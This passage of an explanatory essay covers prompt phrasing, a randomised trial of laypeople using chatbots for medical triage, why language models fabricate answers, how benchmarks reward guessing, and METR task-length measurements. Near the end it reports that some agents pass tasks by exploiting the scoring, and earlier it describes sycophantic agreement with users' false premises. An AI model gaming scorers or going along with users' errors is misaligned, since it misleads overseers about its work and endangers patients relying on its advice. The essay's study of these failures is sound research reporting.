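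The first report, from March 2025, included a test of politeness. According to the marketing site Elite Content Marketer, replacing "Please" with "I order" changed accuracy on single questions by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, but the changes balanced out over the full set of questions. A user who saw only a few of the questions could conclude that rudeness helps or that it hurts, depending on which ones they saw.

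Wharton Generative AI Labs found that threatening the model or offering it a tip likewise had no significant effect on overall results, although results on some individual questions changed dramatically. The researchers could not find a reliable way to predict which questions would benefit.

Expert personas, such as "You are a world-class physics expert", are among the most common prompting suggestions. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, describes a test of six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, for example when the expert's field did not match the question. Telling the models to answer as a layperson, a young child or a toddler often lowered accuracy.

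Asking a model to "think step by step" had a better rationale, because writing out a calculation can change the answer that follows. With the prompt, models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Reasoning models, which generate working before they answer anyway, gained very little and took 20% to 80% longer. The experiment covered eight models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

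### Supplying information and choosing a phrase

Prompts mattered much more in the copying experiment than in these results because the added words supplied more information. A sentence supplies information if it rules out some answers that would otherwise have been acceptable. If the nurse writes that her leaflet is for the parents of children under ten, she rules out every leaflet for adult patients. Telling the model that it is a world-class nurse rules out very little, because she would have wanted an accurate leaflet anyway.

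The Wharton researchers could test phrasing almost by itself, because a good exam question already contains everything needed to answer it. Their results are good evidence against relying on threats, tips or expert titles to improve accuracy, but they don't show that users have nothing to contribute when a request leaves out the reader, the purpose or the facts of the case. The copying task was close to the opposite extreme, because the model had no information about the target except the prompt.

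Some phrases that might affect a model's accuracy also describe the kind of answer to give. If a model is told to "answer as a toddler", the fall in accuracy may partly reflect the model following the instruction, since a toddler would get the physics wrong. Similarly, an expert persona might suit someone who wants technical vocabulary, even if it makes the facts no more reliable. The user could also ask for the vocabulary directly, which would make it easier to tell whether the model had done what she wanted.

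Prompting skill can therefore mean knowing which phrases improve a particular model's answers, or knowing what to tell the model. Knowledge of phrases can become useless when the model changes. For example, the advice to ask for step-by-step working is largely useless for models that do it anyway. Knowing what to tell the model depends more on knowing the task. The travel customer can get the right visa advice without a special phrase, but she has to say which passport she holds.

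## When users make the result worse

A traveller knows which passport she holds, even if she doesn't think to mention it, but a patient often can't tell which of her symptoms matter. She has to choose what to tell the model without the medical knowledge she is asking it for. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a randomised trial that directly tested whether users can supply the information a model lacks.

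Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each read up to two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. The researchers asked them which healthcare service they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and asked them to name every medical condition relevant to that choice. They randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (with internet search) or a control group free to use any source. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Each group gave 600 answers.

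Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the combined list. The scenarios also contained details unrelated to the illness, so participants had to work out what was relevant.

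### From the full case to the final answer

Bean and colleagues also gave each model the whole text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions, with no participant involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
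| Participant's final answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model chose the right service, given the whole scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in about 69% of conversations with participants, a drop of about 26 points. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 34 points. More of the loss therefore came after the model had already named a relevant condition to the participant.

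Part of the second drop may come from how the researchers scored answers. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so a longer answer had a better chance. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, while participants wrote down only 1.33. If a model mentions two conditions and only one is relevant, a participant who picks one at random will miss it half the time. The participants chose little better than random. Of the conditions they listed, 38.7% were relevant, compared with 34.0% of those the models had mentioned.

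Other evidence also suggests that laypeople struggle to tell good medical answers from bad ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patient-style questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, but the laypeople rated all three favourably. The ChatGPT answers that the physicians judged more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. The ten laypeople were a small and unrepresentative sample, with an average age of about 25.

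The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. If 33% of the model users named one, for example, about 46% of the control group would have.

The choice of service matters more to a patient, but the models were less accurate at it. Even when given the whole scenario, they were right only 56.3% of the time on average, and Llama 3's lead over the participants who used it could be due to chance. Across all four groups, participants were right 43.0% of the time, with no clear difference between the control group and the others, and their errors tended to underestimate the urgency. If participants had copied the choices the models made from the whole scenarios, about 44% of their answers would still have been wrong.

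### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one picked at random for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to a question from the model. With so few transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

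A participant given the gallstones scenario, for example, told Command R+ about stomach pains but left out where they were and how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the study took place in the UK. Some users relied on the model's tone, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others handled errors well. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, one user redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion.

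The best-known example from the trial is a pair of messages about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One participant told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. Another participant described the same three symptoms but called the headache the worst ever and said it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told this user to go to the emergency room. Bean told the newspaper that "very, very small words make very big differences".

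Only the second user mentioned the sudden onset, and GPT-4o cited it in its warning. The pair, which Bean and colleagues present as inconsistency between similar messages, is therefore partly a case of underspecification and not a clean example of prompt sensitivity. GPT-4o still handled the first message badly. A stiff neck and pain from light can be signs of meningitis, which it named to the second user, and it could have asked the first how the headache began. Each message also received only one reply, so some of the contrast may be due to randomness in generation.

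### Weak users or well-written cases

One reading of the trial is that the failures came mainly from the users. The models could name a relevant condition in almost every case, and the participants had every fact they needed on the screen and could have pasted the whole scenario into the chat. But many left out important symptoms, and many failed to pick out a relevant condition when the model mentioned one.

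On the other reading, "model alone" is a misleading name for the condition, because the models received better guidance than any participant gave. Three doctors had written each case so that the right service would be unambiguous to a trained professional. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) makes a similar objection to tests that use tidy clinical summaries. Whoever writes the summary has already done much of the triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Real patients may describe a sensation indirectly, confuse two symptoms or dwell on something irrelevant.

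Both readings fit the first drop in the table, but they point to different remedies. The first suggests training users or limiting their role, and the second suggests building models that can take a medical history. Bean favours the second. He told the newspaper that users should not necessarily have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do.

A trial could separate the explanations by varying who writes to the model and who gives the final answer. Bean and colleagues tested the model's answers to doctors' cases, and participants' answers after they had written to the model themselves. They did not test a group that read the model's reply to a complete case and then decided. Most of the overall loss would come from the messages if that group named a relevant condition 85% of the time, and from reading the reply and choosing among its suggestions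 if the group did so only 40% of the time.

Testing two more groups would help explain why the messages were incomplete. Doctors could play the patients and describe the scenarios in their own words, which would show how much medical knowledge improves the description. Laypeople could use a version of the same model that asked a set of questions before giving advice. If this version did as well with laypeople as with doctors, the problem would be more that the chat leaves users to decide what to report than the users themselves.

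*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial that used part of this approach with real patients. Before seeing a specialist, patients used a chatbot alone, used it with help from staff, or did not use it. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of human help, because the chatbot is the same. But the trial's main outcomes were consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication. A chatbot could improve all three without giving correct advice.

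### Why benchmarks and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues compared models' scores on 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, with the results of people using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Higher exam scores were not generally associated with better results for users.

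Exam questions supply the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers. They test medical knowledge, which these models already had, but not whether the model can find out what a patient has left out or whether the patient can understand its reply. The participants' results suffered most at those two steps.

Simulated patients did much better than the real participants, so they may be a poor substitute for people when testing those steps. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, with the scenario in its prompt and instructions to use everyday language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. It consulted each of the three models ten times about each scenario, for 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time.

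The simulated results also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. For each model, the researchers fitted a line to predict people's results on each scenario from the simulated results. A slope of 1 would mean that people's results rose by ten points when the simulated results did. The slopes were 0.20 to 0.33 for the choice of service and −0.17 to −0.01 for naming conditions. Each line was fitted to only ten points, so a weak relationship is possible, but the simulation clearly could not replace testing with people.

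One reason is that a single model, GPT-4o, played every patient. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right service either every time or never, while real people's answers were much more mixed. GPT-4o was also trained on a great deal of medical text, so it may have mentioned the symptoms that belong together even when told to act as if it had no medical knowledge.

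In Laban and colleagues' experiment, the simulated user kept revealing pieces of the instruction for as long as the conversation continued. But nine of the 30 people in the transcripts began with partial information and never added to it, so the losses with real users could be larger than the experiment suggests.

Researchers still use the method with newer models. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.2 ran a triage tool, played its patients and judged the results. People also evaluated the results for 40 cases. This is a useful check on the judge, but it cannot show how real patients would have described their symptoms.

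### Newer models and users with medical training

All three models in the trial date from 2024. OpenAI told the newspaper that its current models are significantly better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version. That ratio is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 2% to 12% of replies or from 15% to 90%.

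Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five models from late 2025 and 2026 without human users. They were responding to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in which Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that OpenAI's health service recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues had made the service choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote messages for 17 scenarios in the style of a patient and ran them without these restrictions. The models gave the right level of urgency in 70.1% of replies, compared with 63.6% under the exam-style rules.

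Requiring models to answer with a letter had a large effect on one asthma case. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 runs with the letter and 25 without. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The models Bean and colleagues tested also had to choose from fixed options when they received the whole scenario, so their 56.3% may underestimate how accurate their advice would have been in their own words.

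These results do not show that newer models have solved the problem with users, because researchers wrote the patient-style messages, each model replied only once, and two language models judged what the replies recommended. Even in this simplified setting, where no patient had to interpret the advice, it was wrong about 30% of the time.

Evidence from trials with people is still limited. Kopka, Wang and colleagues, in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked laypeople to judge how urgently someone needed care before and after using a tool. Accuracy was 54.8% before using a language model and 54.2% after. With a symptom checker, an app designed to assess symptoms, it rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. This is evidence against blaming users alone, because similar people improved with a different tool. However, the researchers describe the symptom checker as high-performing, so its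 advantage may come from better advice as well as from how it gathers information.

Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a registered Chinese trial with a similar before-and-after design, using models from around the start of 2025. The 6,360 participants first answer a question about diagnosis and triage unaided. One group then answers it again with DeepSeek's V3 or R1. Comparing each person's two answers separates what the model adds from what that person already knew, which Bean and colleagues could do only by comparing groups.

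Trials of this kind are scarce. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 review, found four eligible studies, none of which tested a language model. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, another 2026 review, found that the evidence on assessing symptoms comes mainly from what people say about chatbots or intend to do with them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines real use, drawing on 15,555 health conversations from four countries in the Global South. It scores each answer by itself and against what the model could have known about the user, and argues that safeguards should use that knowledge. A patient might then not need to remember to mention a condition that the service already has on record.

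Users like models that ask more questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested a chatbot that asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary one. People who asked both about their own health found the chatbot that asked more questions more helpful and better suited to their situation. But the comparison measured satisfaction, and the laypeople in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* were satisfied with answers that physicians rated very differently.

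Doctors should be better able to judge a model's suggestions, and some do benefit from them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions first unaided and then with a model, producing 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better than those without, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

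The 46 physicians also became easier to mislead when they thought a source cited by the model supported its answer. In those cases, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. Adding a citation may not have caused the whole change, since the physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, and some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing. Overall accuracy still rose, so the gains from accepting good advice must have outweighed the harm from accepting bad advice.

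### Guidance that misleads

The patient with stomach pains told the model too little, but users can also make an answer worse by adding a false premise or by asking a leading question, which suggests its own answer. The title of *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), a paper on how patients frame medical questions, is a leading question because its wording invites a yes. A model's tendency to go along with the user in such cases is called sycophancy. Instruction training may encourage it by rewarding the outputs that people prefer, since people may prefer to hear that they are right.

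Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested a related kind of misleading guidance, using prompts that Ramaswamy and colleagues had released. The prompts described the symptoms of asthma or of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Both cases needed emergency care. Each had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, the barriers to getting care, and whether the message contained an "anchor", a misleading cue about how serious the problem was, such as false reassurance.

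GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 versions. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis versions, and its answers varied particularly with the anchor. A patient who passes on somebody's false reassurance to a model that responds this way could get worse advice than if they had left it out.

The experiment was small and kept the required letter and the ban on clarifying questions, so a model could not ask the patient why she thought the problem was minor. Claude Opus 4.6 might have handled the same cue better in an ordinary chat. The contrast with GPT-5.2 suggests that some models are more prone to this kind of error than others.

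*Faithful or Just Plausible?* measured both the accuracy of models' answers to medical questions and how often those answers matched hints placed in the questions. Both measures were needed because following a correct hint raises accuracy, so accuracy alone does not show how far a model follows the user. A model that agreed with everything would look excellent with users who were already right, even though it would be dangerous for users who were wrong.

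Accurate details from a user can also make a model's answers worse. In two of the 30 transcripts from the Oxford-led trial, the model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. This complicates the advice to give a model as much context as possible, because a user who doesn't know which details matter can't tell which ones will make the answer worse.

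A model shouldn't ignore what users believe, since a woman who has had asthma for years may well recognise an attack. She could describe what she has noticed, say that she suspects asthma, and ask what else might explain it. That gives the model her evidence without asking it to confirm her conclusion. Several participants in the trial instead asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited the replies they could get. Bean and colleagues did not measure whether those people ended up with worse answers.

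## Reliability: how often models fail and whether they signal it

One participant in the medical trial remarked on how confident the AI seemed. According to the fourth premise of the argument for supervision, models do not reliably signal their errors. If so, users can't rely on a model's confidence to tell whether it is right. An accuracy score can't settle whether the premise is true, because giving correct answers and signalling errors are separate kinds of reliability.

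### Four properties of the same answers

Suppose three systems each answer the same five questions ten times and state how confident they are in every answer:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 10, by question | 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 |
| Stated confidence | 99% every time | 80% every time | 100% on the first two questions, 0% on the rest |
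| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Consistency | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the worst question | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 19 points | none | none |

Consistency here is the chance that two of the ten answers to a question get the same mark. For System B, 29 of the 45 possible pairs match. Answer flips also concern consistency, but across different wordings of a question. The last row shows calibration, which compares a system's stated confidence with how often it is right at that level.

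A and B have the same average accuracy but fail in different ways. A gives the same wrong answer to the fifth question every time, with 99% confidence. B has no question that it always gets wrong, and if its errors are independent, a majority vote over nine of its answers to a true-or-false question would be right about 98% of the time. B is also perfectly calibrated, but it states 80% confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so its stated confidence doesn't help a user tell them apart.

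C is the least accurate of the three but may be the safest to use without supervision. A program could discard every answer with 0% confidence and keep the rest, all of which would be right.

### Why a false answer reads like a true one

A model generates false sentences in the same way as true ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why the errors that remain after training are hard to spot. Large models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn what a date looks like without learning which date belongs to whom.

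In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Each answer was a well-formed date, so a user who asked only once would have had no reason to suspect it.

They also prove a lower limit on such errors for models that have been through only the first stage of training. The proof turns the model into a classifier, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of false statements the model could plausibly make. They test the classifier on a mixture of half true statements and half false ones, and show that

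error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates a false statement, and V is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those in the training text, and should be small after the first stage.

If a birthday never appears in the training text and a model gives all 365 dates the same probability, each date gets 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, which is one divided by the number of false dates, so the classifier rejects every date. It is therefore wrong about all the true statements, which are half of the test. With δ at zero, the limit is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is how often a blind guess at a birthday would be wrong.

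The same reasoning covers facts that appear only once. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no falsehoods. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because models have often fabricated references even though published works tend to be mentioned many times. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the Nature version of the paper, suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

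### The reward for guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain, which means replying "I don't know" or otherwise making no claim. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points, and abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer instead scores −1, the guess averages 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 points, so abstaining scores higher.

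For a chance p of being right and a penalty L for being wrong,

expected score = p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows the expected score of two guesses, one with a 30% chance of being right and one with an 80% chance:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess pays if the chance is above | 30% guess | 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
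| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with factual errors. The researchers propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the main benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess or abstain depending on the penalty.

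In February 2026 they tested whether scoring models on accuracy discourages a simple safeguard. Four models each answered the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark twice, then judged whether their two answers to each question agreed. If the answers agreed, the model gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows percentages of all questions. The error figures are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

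| Model | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The safeguard removed at least 1.9 times as many wrong answers as right ones from every model, but it would lower each model's score on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it raised all four scores. Most of the remaining wrong answers were ones that a model had given twice, as System A did on its fifth question.

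### Objections to the incentive account

The experiment shows that a developer would get a higher accuracy score by leaving out the safeguard, but not that any developer left one out for that reason. Three of the four authors work or used to work at OpenAI, and they put much of the blame on benchmarks instead of on the companies that choose to train for them. Even if the incentive is real, a developer can accept a lower score. OpenAI itself released GPT-5 mini, which scored slightly lower on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini because it abstained far more often.

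*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a model only computes the next token, so it never chooses between answering and abstaining. On this view, incentives can change the style of the output, but the model will always generate something. This is true of the mechanism, but "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and training can make it more likely. That training is useful if it makes "I don't know" more likely on questions the model would otherwise answer wrongly.

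Some of Kalai and colleagues' results suggest that when a model declines to answer, its answer would probably have been wrong. In its ordinary setting, GPT-5 mini answered 36.8% of the SimpleQA questions and got 16.0% of all the questions right, so about 43% of its answers were correct. When told to make its best guess every time, it answered 98.5% of the questions and got 21.8% of all the questions right. The additional answers covered 61.7% of the questions but raised the share answered correctly by only 5.8 points. If the model did equally well both times on the questions it had originally answered, only about 9% of the additional answers were right.

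Training experiments also support the incentive account. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that gives a model some reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Sources also disagree about whether fabrication can be eliminated. OpenAI denies that it is inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that some fabrication is unavoidable and that grading makes it worse. The two positions are closer than they look, because a model that abstained on everything would never fabricate, but a useful model has to answer some questions on which it might be wrong. The theory in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala,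 2023) likewise applies to models that predict text well. It allows that later training can reduce their false statements, though this makes them somewhat less calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed remedy also has a practical weakness, because users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers. A patient who types in her symptoms does not add that a wrong answer carries a nine-point penalty, so the model would have to infer the stakes from the question.

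### The 2024 study of avoidance

In 2024, models seemed to be getting worse at declining questions they could not answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared successive models in several families in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024). The early models often avoided questions, but the larger ones with more instruction training did so less and often gave plausible wrong answers instead.

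A model's accuracy and its number of wrong answers can both rise when it avoids fewer questions. Suppose an old model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and avoids 50, while its successor answers 50 correctly, gets 45 wrong and avoids 5. The successor is more accurate, but it also gives users more than twice as many wrong answers.

Users also could not protect themselves by asking only easy questions. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, says in Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that the models' performance did not match people's sense of how difficult a task was. Contrary to the usual advice, Schellaert says in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that "user supervision to correct errors is not the solution", because people rely on models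 too much and fail to recognise wrong results.

Zhou and colleagues later published dozens of similar failures by models released too late for the study, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe these examples as anecdotal, so the examples show that the problems persisted but not how common they were.

Since then, some models have started abstaining much more often. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 1% for o4-mini. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions in the February 2026 experiment.

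Scores have also risen on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Its index runs from −100 to 100, with zero meaning equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Right answers raise the score, wrong ones lower it, and abstentions are not penalized. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero at launch, and the best scored 13. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43.

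Much of that progress may come from greater knowledge rather than greater restraint. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, the model got about 24% wrong and gave a partial answer or none on only about 9%. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer almost three times out of four. The pattern Zhou and colleagues described therefore seems to persist in at least one of the strongest current models, although that model is right far more often than the models of 2024.

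### Why published error rates don't compare

That "three out of four" is what Artificial Analysis calls a hallucination rate: wrong answers as a share of all questions that the model did not answer correctly. OpenAI uses the same term for wrong answers as a share of all questions. The choice makes a large difference:

| Share of answers that were wrong | GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA | o4-mini, SimpleQA | Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience |
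|---|---|---|---|
| Out of all questions | 26% | 75% | about 24% |
| Out of questions it answered | 54% | 76% | about 25% |
| Out of questions it did not get right | 33% | 99% | about 73% |

GPT-5 mini and Claude Fable 5.1 look equally reliable in the first row, but Fable looks twice as reliable in the second and GPT-5 mini looks twice as reliable in the third. The two models were given different questions, so none of these comparisons is fair, but they show that changing the denominator of a headline figure can be enough to reverse which model looks more reliable.

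A model can also get a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience in September 2026, at 1%. OpenAI explains how this can happen with the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate whether that is enough to answer. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore judges a low share of answered questions only alongside the error rate on those answers.

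The questions and settings also vary. People wrote SimpleQA's questions to test short facts, while a language model generated the AA-Omniscience questions from academic and industry sources. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models only on his own life, because he could recognise any false statement about it. Even the same questions can give different results. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5 mini made errors on 26% of SimpleQA and abstained on 52%, but when Kalai and colleagues ran the test through another service, the figures were about 21% and 63%.

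These tests also count every wrong answer, whether the model invented it or repeated a common mistake, so the rate for invented answers alone would be lower. The error rate a user sees depends on what she asks. Someone who asks for the capitals of large countries will get far fewer wrong answers than someone who asks for dates from local obituaries.

Calibration has to be measured separately from accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, most models had a calibration error above 70% when Kalai and colleagues reviewed it. They warn against reading this as a rate of fabrication. A model that always stated 0% confidence would have no calibration error if all its answers were wrong, and the maximum if they were all right.

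Their experiment with penalties is more relevant to unattended use because it tests whether a model withholds its doubtful answers. They told the four models that they would lose three points for each error, or offered an equivalent reward for abstaining, so a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but without the safeguard all four had negative scores at penalties of three and nine points, which is worse than if they had never answered. Each must therefore have been right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered at the lower penalty, and fewer than 90% at the higher one. These models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

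### How errors add up over long work

An error rate that seems small for one answer can be serious in a task with many steps. If a task has 100 independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To finish 95% of such tasks without an error, a model would need to succeed on about 99.95% of steps.

In real work, a model can often correct its mistakes. When a coding agent makes a mistake, the program may crash, and the agent can read the message and fix the line. If it fixes nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of finishing rises from 37% to about 90%. But a model needs some sign of a mistake before it can fix it. A wrong date in a report doesn't crash anything, and later steps may build on it, as models built on their premature answers when users gave instructions in pieces.

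METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures success on long tasks directly. It times skilled people on software, machine-learning and security tasks, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a curve to each model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, b sets how quickly success falls as t increases, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Both horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

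METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that failures are concentrated in some tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a 50% success rate may therefore behave more like System A than System B, and running it again will not help with the tasks it always fails.

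An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* takes more exact values from METR's data file, about 17.4 hours at 50% (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55.1 hours) and about 3.1 hours at 80% (1.6 to 6.7 hours). A user who can accept failure half the time could therefore give the model tasks that take a person two working days, but needing four successes out of five limits the tasks to about three hours, less than a fifth as long.

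The drop from the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is steeper than it would be if failures occurred independently at a constant rate per hour of work. At a constant rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours would have an 80% horizon of 5.6 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the same calculation gives 3.9 hours, but METR's value is about 70 minutes. All six models that Metavert lists have shorter 80% horizons than this calculation predicts. The intervals are wide, but this pattern would be expected if some short tasks contain an obstacle that the model can't get past.

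An 80% success rate is still a low standard for work that nobody checks. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curve for Claude Mythos Preview to 99% would give a horizon of between three and four minutes. That estimate is far too uncertain to plan with, but METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, which is some reason to think they grow as models improve.

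Even the published horizons may be too long. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals that a program can check, and agents do worse on messier work. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Some agents also pass by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work, and someone who relied on the automatic score alone would accept those runs as finished work. On tasks longer than eight hours, according to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 11 hours if runs that exploited the scoring counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

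## What has followed when text was used without checking

When people use a language model's wrong answers in their work without checking them, they can harm clients, patients and readers who never saw the prompt. Courts keep some of the best records of this, because a judge who finds an invented case in a brief usually demands an explanation and publishes it.

### Court filings

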